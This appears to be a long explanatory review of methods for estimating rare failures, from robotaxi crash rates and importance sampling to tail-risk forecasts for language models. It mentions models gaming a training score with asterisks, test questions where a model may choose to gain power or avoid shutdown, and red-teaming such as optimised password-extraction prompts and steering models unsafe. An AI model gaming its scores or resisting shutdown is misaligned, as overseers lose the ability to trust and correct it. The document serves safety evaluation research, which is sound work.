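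The choice of comparison adds more uncertainty than chance does. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) attributes the study to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and gives a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is 90%. The two analyses cover different mileage and evidently count different things. Together they are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on city streets.

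Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers exclude freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a section of a freeway near San Francisco that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

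The company had already paused these rides once in 2026, after similar incidents in May, and had made changes before resuming them. According to the regulator, the company's cars kept entering construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. An update may have made the cars either safer or less safe than their record.

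Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not add to its crash count, however close the cars came to workers or machinery. The ban shows that a fleet with an excellent average can repeat a specific and potentially lethal mistake. It doesn't refute the 82% reduction, which concerns average performance on other roads. Waymo has to show the regulator that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways.

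## Sampling failures deliberately and correcting the estimate

In random testing, most episodes cover situations the agent handles easily. With importance sampling, testers who know which situations are difficult can run those more often than they occur in real use, then correct the estimate for the difference.

Suppose 1% of the scenes a car meets are hard, that it fails in one hard scene out of 1,000, and that it never fails in the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. In 100,000 random test scenes, testers would see one failure on average and have a 37% chance of seeing none.

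Now suppose the testers pick a hard scene half of the time. Hard scenes then come up 50 times as often as in real use, so each failure in one should count as 1/50 of a failure. In 100,000 episodes the testers can expect 50 failures, which together count as one, so the estimate is again one in 100,000. But it is much more precise, because the typical error is about 14% with 50 expected failures, compared with 100% with only one.

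In general, let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in real use and q(x) its probability in the tests. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the importance weight. The estimate is right on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, because x comes up in proportion to q(x), and multiplying by p(x)/q(x) turns that back into p(x).

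The correction depends on an accurate p. If hard scenes make up 3% of real driving instead of 1%, the true failure rate is three times the estimate, and more tests won't reveal the error. Importance sampling also can't account for anything the simulator leaves out, such as ambulances.

### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

Testers seldom have a list of hard scenes, so Uesato and colleagues train a network to predict the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting condition. The finished humanoid agent falls too rarely to be a practical source of training data for this network. Collecting even 100 falls would take 11 million episodes, while training the agent took fewer than 300,000.

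Their solution is to learn from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often. This requires no extra episodes because training already produces the data. The researchers ignore the beginning of training, when the agent fails very frequently, and use the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. The network also receives how far each version had been trained and how much random noise training was adding to its actions.

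This assumes that weak and strong versions have trouble with the same conditions. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g is the difficulty of condition x and h is the weakness of version θ. The network can then learn g from the weak versions, which fail often. It may get h badly wrong for the final agent, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it doesn't change how the conditions compare. But if the final agent fails in new ways, the predictor will select the wrong conditions to test.

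To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives the results for the median agent.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
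| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Estimating a failure rate takes more episodes than finding one failure, because the tests have to cover every kind of failure. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues sample conditions in proportion to p(x) × √f(x), where p(x) is the probability of condition x in normal use and f(x) is the predicted probability that it causes a failure. If two conditions are equally common but one is predicted to be 100 times as likely to cause a failure, they test it ten times as often.

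The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. The part of the variance that depends on q is the sum of p(x)² f(x)/q(x) over all conditions, which is smallest when q is proportional to p√f. In the driving example, suppose the easy scenes also fail, but only once in ten million. The square-root rule then gives hard scenes about half of the tests and makes the variance about 25 times smaller than in random testing. Making q proportional to pf instead would give hard scenes 99% of the tests, but the variance would be no smaller than in random testing. Most campaigns would be nearly right, but occasionally an easy scene would fail, count as about 100 failures and badly inflate the estimate.

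To check the method, the researchers measured the true failure rates with millions of random episodes. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time, from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, but without the predictor, testing the humanoid took more episodes than training it. With the predictor, testing took about a twentieth as many episodes as training.

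The method also helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid, most of which did not fail in random testing. It quickly found failures in the weak versions, and the version chosen this way was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

This is strong evidence that the method works, because the researchers knew the true rates. But it comes from two simulated tasks in which the earlier and final versions evidently failed in similar ways.

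### Failures that the sampler seldom visits

The main weakness of importance sampling is that it can miss a whole kind of failure. Suppose the car also has an unsuspected failure that happens once in every 200,000 easy scenes. The true overall rate is then about 1.5 in 100,000. Half of the 100,000 tests take place in easy scenes, so the testers can expect 0.25 failures of this kind and have a 78% chance of seeing none. If they see none, their estimate will be around one in 100,000, which is a third too low.

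If one such failure occurs, its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, as much as 99 failures in hard scenes. The estimate then jumps to about three in 100,000, twice the true rate. So the estimate is right on average but usually too low, like a plain count of failures in a short test campaign.

Focusing more on the known danger makes this worse. If the testers spent 99% of their episodes on hard scenes, they would miss the hidden failure 99.5% of the time.

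Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem but give two reasons why it should be less of one in their experiments. First, a predictor trained on weak agents usually overestimates the risk, so it is less likely to rule out a dangerous condition. Second, the humanoid's predictor compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones from training. When none of them is close, its output moves towards 50%, so unfamiliar poses get plenty of tests. That doesn't help if the dangerous condition looks just like the safe ones.

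A common check is the effective sample size of the weights w:

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of observations when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In the driving example, 50 failures with a weight of 0.02 each give an effective sample size of 50, the maximum possible. Adding one failure from an easy scene, which has a much larger weight, reduces it to 2.3.

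A low value is therefore a useful warning that the estimate rests on a few episodes, but a high value is poor evidence of safety, since here the check gives a perfect result while the estimate misses a third of the risk. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use the measure to tune their sampler in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, but warn that it can't show whether the sampler missed some failures entirely.

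Testers can cap the weights by drawing a share λ of the tests from the real-use distribution. Then q(x) is at least λp(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a single failure counts as at most ten. But this only guarantees that neglected situations come up at least a tenth as often as in real use, so a rare failure among them will probably still go unseen.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside importance sampling. Testers use the estimate from the random tests if those find several failures, and the estimate from importance sampling otherwise. At worst, this takes twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

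The random half also limits the rate of failures that the sampler could have missed. If the random half contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the total failure rate, including the kinds of failure the sampler misses. To claim a rate far below that limit, testers must trust that the sampler covers every important kind of failure.

### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

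Another approach uses the fact that near-crashes are more common than crashes. Suppose F₁ is the event that the car comes within some distance of a wall, F₂ that it comes closer still, and so on up to Fₘ, the crash. Then

P(crash) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁).

A probability of one in 100,000 is the product of five probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. Estimating the five and multiplying them is called splitting, and the version below is called subset simulation.

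1. Run the agent from 1,000 random starting conditions, and record how close the car came to a wall in each.
2. Keep the 100 conditions that brought it closest. The largest distance among them is the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these conditions and run the agent again, keeping a change only if the car still comes within the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 conditions again. An additional rule for accepting changes keeps likely conditions more common than unlikely ones.
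4. Set a new threshold in the same way, and repeat until the threshold reaches an actual crash.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

For a crash rate of one in 100,000, this takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 episodes. If the runs were independent, the typical error would be about 21%, and random testing would need about 2.2 million episodes to match it. The real error is larger because the conditions in each stage come from the same 100 and so resemble one another.

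Splitting needs a graded score. If the testers recorded only whether the car crashed, the first 1,000 episodes would almost certainly all score zero, and the testers could not pick out the 100 that came closest to a crash. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not comparing their method with splitting. But their tasks have natural graded scores, such as the distance to the wall or the lowest height of the humanoid's head, so a comparison using those would have been informative.

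The score also has to rise as a run approaches any important kind of failure. If the score measures closeness to a collision, a car that drives smoothly past an ambulance at a safe distance gets a low score, so the first stage would probably discard that run.

Sampling is also harder when a system can fail in several unrelated ways, because the early stages may keep only some of them. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling, using a mixture of sampling distributions that can cover more than one failure region. In numerical examples, the method accurately estimated probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000.

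### Collisions found by attacking a truck's planner

Engineers can use the same ideas to search for failures without estimating how often they happen. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck in simulation. They had another vehicle cut in front of the truck and added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

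One of their methods, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chooses the errors. The attacker gets a higher reward for causing a collision and for using errors that are likely to occur. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, tightens a threshold much as splitting does. It keeps the 30% of error sequences that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, trains a generative model on them, draws new sequences from the model, and repeats the process.

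| Source of the errors | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

The same truck in the same scenario therefore has three very different collision rates, depending on how the errors are chosen. The 94.6% rate measures how effective the attacker is, not how often the truck would normally crash. A tester could estimate a failure rate by weighting each collision by p/q, but this would not work well here because the attacker had settled on a single pattern of errors and would miss collisions with other causes.

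*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches of this type usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. The diffusion method found more varied and more likely collisions, but it used over 20 times as much computation per collision.

Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs give an upper limit of about one in 670 for the failure rate in this scenario, but the researchers don't estimate the rate itself. The runs assume unusually poor sensors, with the largest errors that a hypothetical safety specification would allow rather than errors measured on a real sensor. A truck whose sensors meet the specification should therefore do at least as well.

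A collision found this way isn't always the planner's fault. Of nine collisions the diffusion method found, four were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. The planner's mistakes caused the other five.

The attacks are still useful to an engineer who wants to fix the truck. Warner and colleagues reduced 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing to three typical patterns of error, and replaying those patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

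There is less evidence that importance sampling can produce reliable failure rates for physical robots. Uesato and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Schmerling and Pavone for estimating the collision probability of a robot's motion controller. That method needed an analytic model of the environment, which a learned agent in city traffic does not have.

### Rare answers from language models

A language model usually picks each token, a word or part of a word, with some randomness, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%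 of them.

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction that makes refusals less likely. They collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can blend the two models' predictions or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

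With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

The estimates can also change greatly with the wording of a question. The model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 19% when asked a paraphrase of the same question. The lower estimate is less certain than it looks, because the researchers checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, too few to confirm a probability of one in a million. They also excluded from this check any question whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answer.

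Yang and colleagues checked their method at much lower probabilities on events whose true probability they could calculate, mostly a particular word appearing in a short text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so adding up the chosen word's probabilities gives an accurate answer even if the model never writes the word.

The method retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it required on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, including the computation for training the copy. Once the copy was trained, 128 samples were enough to put 95% of the estimates for GPT-2 Small within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Estimates this imprecise would still easily distinguish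 a risk of one in 100 million from one in 10,000.

The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the best saving was 11-fold. For the most common of these events, with a probability of 0.7%, the method used about 146 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, because waiting for such an event takes less computation than training a copy of the model to produce it.

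Yang and colleagues also point out that a standard measure of accuracy, the mean squared relative error, penalizes underestimates too lightly. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of just 1. For an event with a probability of one in ten billion, ordinary sampling with 128 samples has a mean squared relative error of nearly 80 million, because in the rare case that the event occurs, the estimate is far too high. By this measure, always estimating zero would look nearly 80 million times better than ordinary sampling.

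Something similar happened in their own tests, where the greatest apparent improvement was for a word whose probability the estimators badly underestimated. They therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too low is as bad as one ten times too high, and an estimate of zero has infinite error.

### Very reliable models and models behind an interface

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for difficult questions instead of rare answers. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were heavily concentrated in particular versions. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

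Their program starts with random versions, identifies which values occur in the failures and draws those values more often in the next round. It also mixes in 10% to 50% of ordinary random versions as a safeguard. This reduced the number of test questions needed for the same precision by a factor of up to 156, though most reductions were below 20-fold and some were close to nothing.

The 156-fold saving also depended on how the researchers defined a failure. They had the model attempt each question 16 times and took the most common answer, which removes occasional slips and leaves systematic mistakes. With four attempts per question, the saving for the same model and problem was only about 6%.

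Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues could estimate were well above one in 100,000, despite their paper's title. On one problem, the rates for three models ranged from 25 to 61 in 100,000. When a model made no mistakes in a million questions, the researchers could report only an ordinary upper limit of about five in a million. Their program learns from failures, so it can't start when failures are too rare to find at random. Uesato and colleagues avoid this by learning from weaker agents, and Yang and colleagues by training on a measure that rises before the event occurs.

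RareTrap, the estimator by Eshra and colleagues, uses splitting and needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose inner workings are secret. One of its graded scores is the length of the answer, and the failure is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each passed by a tenth of the prompts in its stage. In the last stage, 33.5% of the prompts led to answers of 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimate was

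0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, in which random sampling would have found about one such answer.

But this estimate doesn't measure how often users would get such an answer. RareTrap uses a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts, and the results depend heavily on that model. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts.

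RareTrap agreed well with random sampling in the four cases where the two were compared. The paper makes no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer events.

### What changes when an agent works for hours

None of these papers estimates how often a large agent causes a catastrophe during a long task and then compares the estimate with a known rate. Yang and colleagues used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and texts of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues used somewhat larger models but tested only single answers without extended reasoning. An agent that manages a company's files may produce many thousands of tokens, and its actions change what it encounters next.

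Long tasks are hard for importance sampling because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If the original model is on average 1.2 times as likely as the altered one to produce each token in a 50-token run, the run's weight is about 9,100. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token gives a weight of about 21,000. A few such runs could then determine the whole estimate.

Some evidence on this point is encouraging. For one group of very rare events, Yang and colleagues measured a saving of about 1,750-fold for ten tokens and still 949-fold for 50. But an agent produces far more than 50 tokens in an ordinary task.

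Directing the search is also harder. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes data. They suggest training the altered model to issue delete commands, since the disaster can't happen without one. Attempts made without the extra permissions would waste some samples but do little harm to the estimate. It would be much worse if the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, because the search would neglect that route and the estimate would probably be too low.

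Estimating a failure rate this way also requires a model of the system's surroundings. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations by simulating the user's replies. The estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulated user is, just as a car's estimated failure rate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

A failure rate for a single task also may not apply to a series of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that tasks are independent, and notes that agents with memory or tools can violate this assumption. If an agent saves a false belief in its memory on Monday, it may make the same mistake every day for the rest of the week.

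Finally, such estimates are very hard to check. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a probability of one in a billion to within about 10% would take around 100 billion ordinary runs. They could avoid those runs for single words because a model's predictions include the probabilities of words it never writes. Deleting a company's database depends on a long series of actions and on how other systems respond, so there is no comparable shortcut.

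## Estimating failures that no test has shown

A test run that ends without a failure can still show how close the agent came to one, but a count of failures doesn't include this information. If testers give each run a near-miss score that rises as the run gets closer to failure, they can see how the highest scores grow with the number of runs and extrapolate that growth to far more runs than they could carry out.

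### Forecasting from near misses

For language models, Jones and colleagues base the score on the probability p that a query produces a harmful answer. A query that got a refusal this time may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting dangerous instructions. If the harmful answer is a specific text, a program can calculate p from the model's own predictions without waiting for the model to write it. Otherwise, testers have to sample many answers to each query. The score is

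ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises: ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The forecast takes four steps:

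1. Score m test queries and rank them.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and treat the i-th highest as one that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would reach.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares against the scores.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in real use, and read off the score of the worst query.

Suppose a tester scores 999 queries and none produces a harmful answer. The riskiest query has p = 0.001, the tenth riskiest has p = 0.0001, and the scores between them lie exactly on a line. Each tenfold increase in rarity then adds about 0.29 to the score.

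| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tenth highest in the test) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (highest in the test) | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 0.05 |

Over a million queries, the riskiest one would have about a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer. On this line, the riskiest 1% of those queries would together produce about five harmful answers, although no single query is likely to produce one.

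Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

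The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Many of these larger errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02.

The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power or avoid being switched off. The researchers varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, respectively, when none of the tested instructions had made the bad choice more likely than the alternative, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

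These forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast, one of which is that the tail stays straight up to the size of the deployment. If the scores level off, the forecast will be too high, and if they climb faster, it will be too low.

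The other assumption is that the test set contains every kind of input that produces the highest scores in real use. Suppose that one query in 100,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. The 999 test queries have a 99% chance of including no such query, but a million queries in real use will contain about ten. The worst query then has a 90% chance of producing a harmful answer, not the 5% in the forecast, and the trick alone produces about nine harmful answers. If the test set misses the trick, the scores are the same as if the trick didn't exist, so fitting a better curve to them would not correct the forecast.

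The most serious objection to extrapolation is that ordinary inputs may reveal little about how a model handles unusual ones. Schwarzer and Niekum accept that no method of forecasting from ordinary inputs alone can succeed in that case. They also prove that in a large enough deployment, the highest scores from two sets of inputs can differ by any amount, even if the sets are almost identical by standard measures of overall difference.

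Chance tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 44 scores as one that 1 prompt in 45 would reach, but it is usually rarer, about 1 in 79 when averaged on the logarithmic scale used for the line. This error is largest for the top score, so the line climbs too fast. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that with ten scores, a perfectly straight tail and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the worst score expected from 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment has. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were too low only about a third of the time.

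This margin was not enough on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, the largest over 100 times the size of the smallest, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

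A test of 44 prompts is very small. Whether the forecast is too high or too low also depends on what the testers measure and how many prompts they use. With 5,000 prompts, the average forecast was too high for reply length and for a toxicity rating, perhaps because both have a maximum that a straight-line forecast exceeds. For the offensive-word score on one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same margin.

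### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. They randomly split a large collection of tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small set, compare the line with the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference. Then they split the tasks again and repeat the process.

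A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one group of runs, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore block the part of each adjustment that would raise a risk score.

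With that safeguard and a new split at every step, training cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for simply training the model not to leak. The rare danger was attack prompts optimised by a program. They made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

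In the other main experiment, a reinforcement learning agent has ten steps to get from a start cell on an 8 × 8 grid to a goal at least five steps away. It gains 1 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.01 for each step and 1 for entering a trap. The agent receives the whole layout as input, including the traps, so unlike in the ambulance example, no feature is missing. Nearly all layouts have no traps, but in 80 out of 52,000 (about 0.15%), traps fill roughly three quarters of the grid.

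The near-miss score is the agent's expected regret, which is the gap between its expected return and the best possible return in that layout. The researchers could calculate it exactly because the grid itself involves no chance. The agent, a small neural network, first trained on 192 layouts. Each test set then had 96 layouts and each deployment set had 1,920. At those sizes, about 86% of test sets contain no layout with traps, so most forecasts are based only on trap-free grids. About 95% of deployment sets contain at least one layout with traps.

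On new layouts, forecastability training cut the squared error by a factor of 14. It also raised the average return by 27% and cut the worst regret by more than two thirds. But ordinary training for higher return cut the error by a factor of 15, so this result alone gives no reason to train for predictability. Forecastability training did better only after a simple correction to the forecasts, learned from the training layouts, which raised the factors to 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training. When the researchers estimated each score from 16 sampled episodes instead of calculating it, the factors without correction were about 30 for forecastability training and 10 for ordinary training, though the results varied widely between runs.

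These experiments don't solve the problem of an unknown danger, because the models were trained on the same rare kinds of task they later faced. Together, the gridworld agent's 20 training sets contained about 62 layouts with traps, and a developer with that many examples already knows about the traps. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when someone needs repeated forecasts from small test sets.

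Training against a score can also make the score meaningless. In the first runs on toxic prompts, the models learned to begin their replies with asterisks. The probability of an offensive first word fell sharply and the forecasts improved, but the models' answers to ordinary questions became useless. A gentler version of the training penalised changes to the first word of a reply. It cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

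### Estimating risk from a network's internals

All these forecasts start from scored tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe by analysing the network itself, without finding an input that causes one.

In the proposal's example, an AI assistant suggests engineering plans, and a second program, a catastrophe detector, judges whether a plan would cause large-scale harm. Suppose the detector flags a plan only if 20 internal features of the system are active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible number of tests would produce this event, but its probability can be calculated by measuring how often each feature is active.

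A real network has no such list of features, so the Center's simplest method follows the inputs through the network layer by layer. It describes the numbers in one layer, called activations, with a bell curve in many dimensions, which has an average for each activation and a covariance for each pair. It then finds the bell curve that best matches the next layer's activations, and repeats this step until it reaches the detector's final output.

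The weak point is the assumption that things are independent when nobody has found a connection between them. If one input in a million activates all 20 features together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶, 34 orders of magnitude above the estimate. The Center gives an example in which one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer recomputes it and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but a method that doesn't track how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

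The Alignment Research Center presents the layer-by-layer approach as an illustration and calls it fundamentally flawed. It also accepts that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general. It hopes that even a rough estimate might distinguish a system that sometimes chooses to cause harm from one that could cause harm only by accident, because the first should do so far more often.

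That would still require a catastrophe detector, which nobody knows how to build reliably. A weaker AI system might serve as one, but a more capable system could produce plans whose danger the weaker one cannot recognise. The method also needs a description of the possible inputs. If that description omits a cue that triggers a failure, the estimate will not include that failure.

### Extrapolation against search

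*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this kind of extrapolation with importance sampling, which searches for the inputs that cause the rare event. Wu and Hilton fed random text to three very small language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with over four billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

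The paper's main extrapolation method splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 10,000 runs. Each part would be unusual in six or seven of the real runs, but probably never both in the same run. Both would be unusual in about 43 of the artificial runs. This gives a probability of one in 100 million, which is correct if the parts are independent.

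Both versions of importance sampling did better than this method, which did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton argue that extrapolation could still do better than importance sampling when searching for inputs that cause the rare output is impractical. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random gives an estimate of its probability.

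The ranking also depends on the measure of error. Many of the estimates in this comparison were zero, which the chosen measure can't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed a measure that accepts zeros. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the pairing method tended to overestimate because its two parts were not independent.

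Parulekar and Liu also propose applying splitting to activations, moving towards the rare event in stages. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method beat the pairing method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the pairing method could do better. Penalising underestimates more makes sense for a catastrophe, but an overestimate is a poor safety margin if its size is unpredictable.

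This evidence covers single output tokens from networks with at most four layers. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about involves long sequences of outputs or actions, and that a developer could easily filter out one forbidden word.

### What the ambulance leaves in the data

None of these methods would reveal the ambulance failure in the driving example. Because the car's network receives the same input from an ambulance as from a white van, no analysis of its activations can distinguish the two. An oracle could give the encounter a high near-miss score only if a test included an ambulance.

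Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to score queries after release and updating the forecast as new ones arrive. The forecast would then include new kinds of input once they appear. This gives a useful warning if the first examples are near misses, such as an ambulance that squeezes past the car, but the warning comes too late for the patient if the car blocks the first ambulance it meets.
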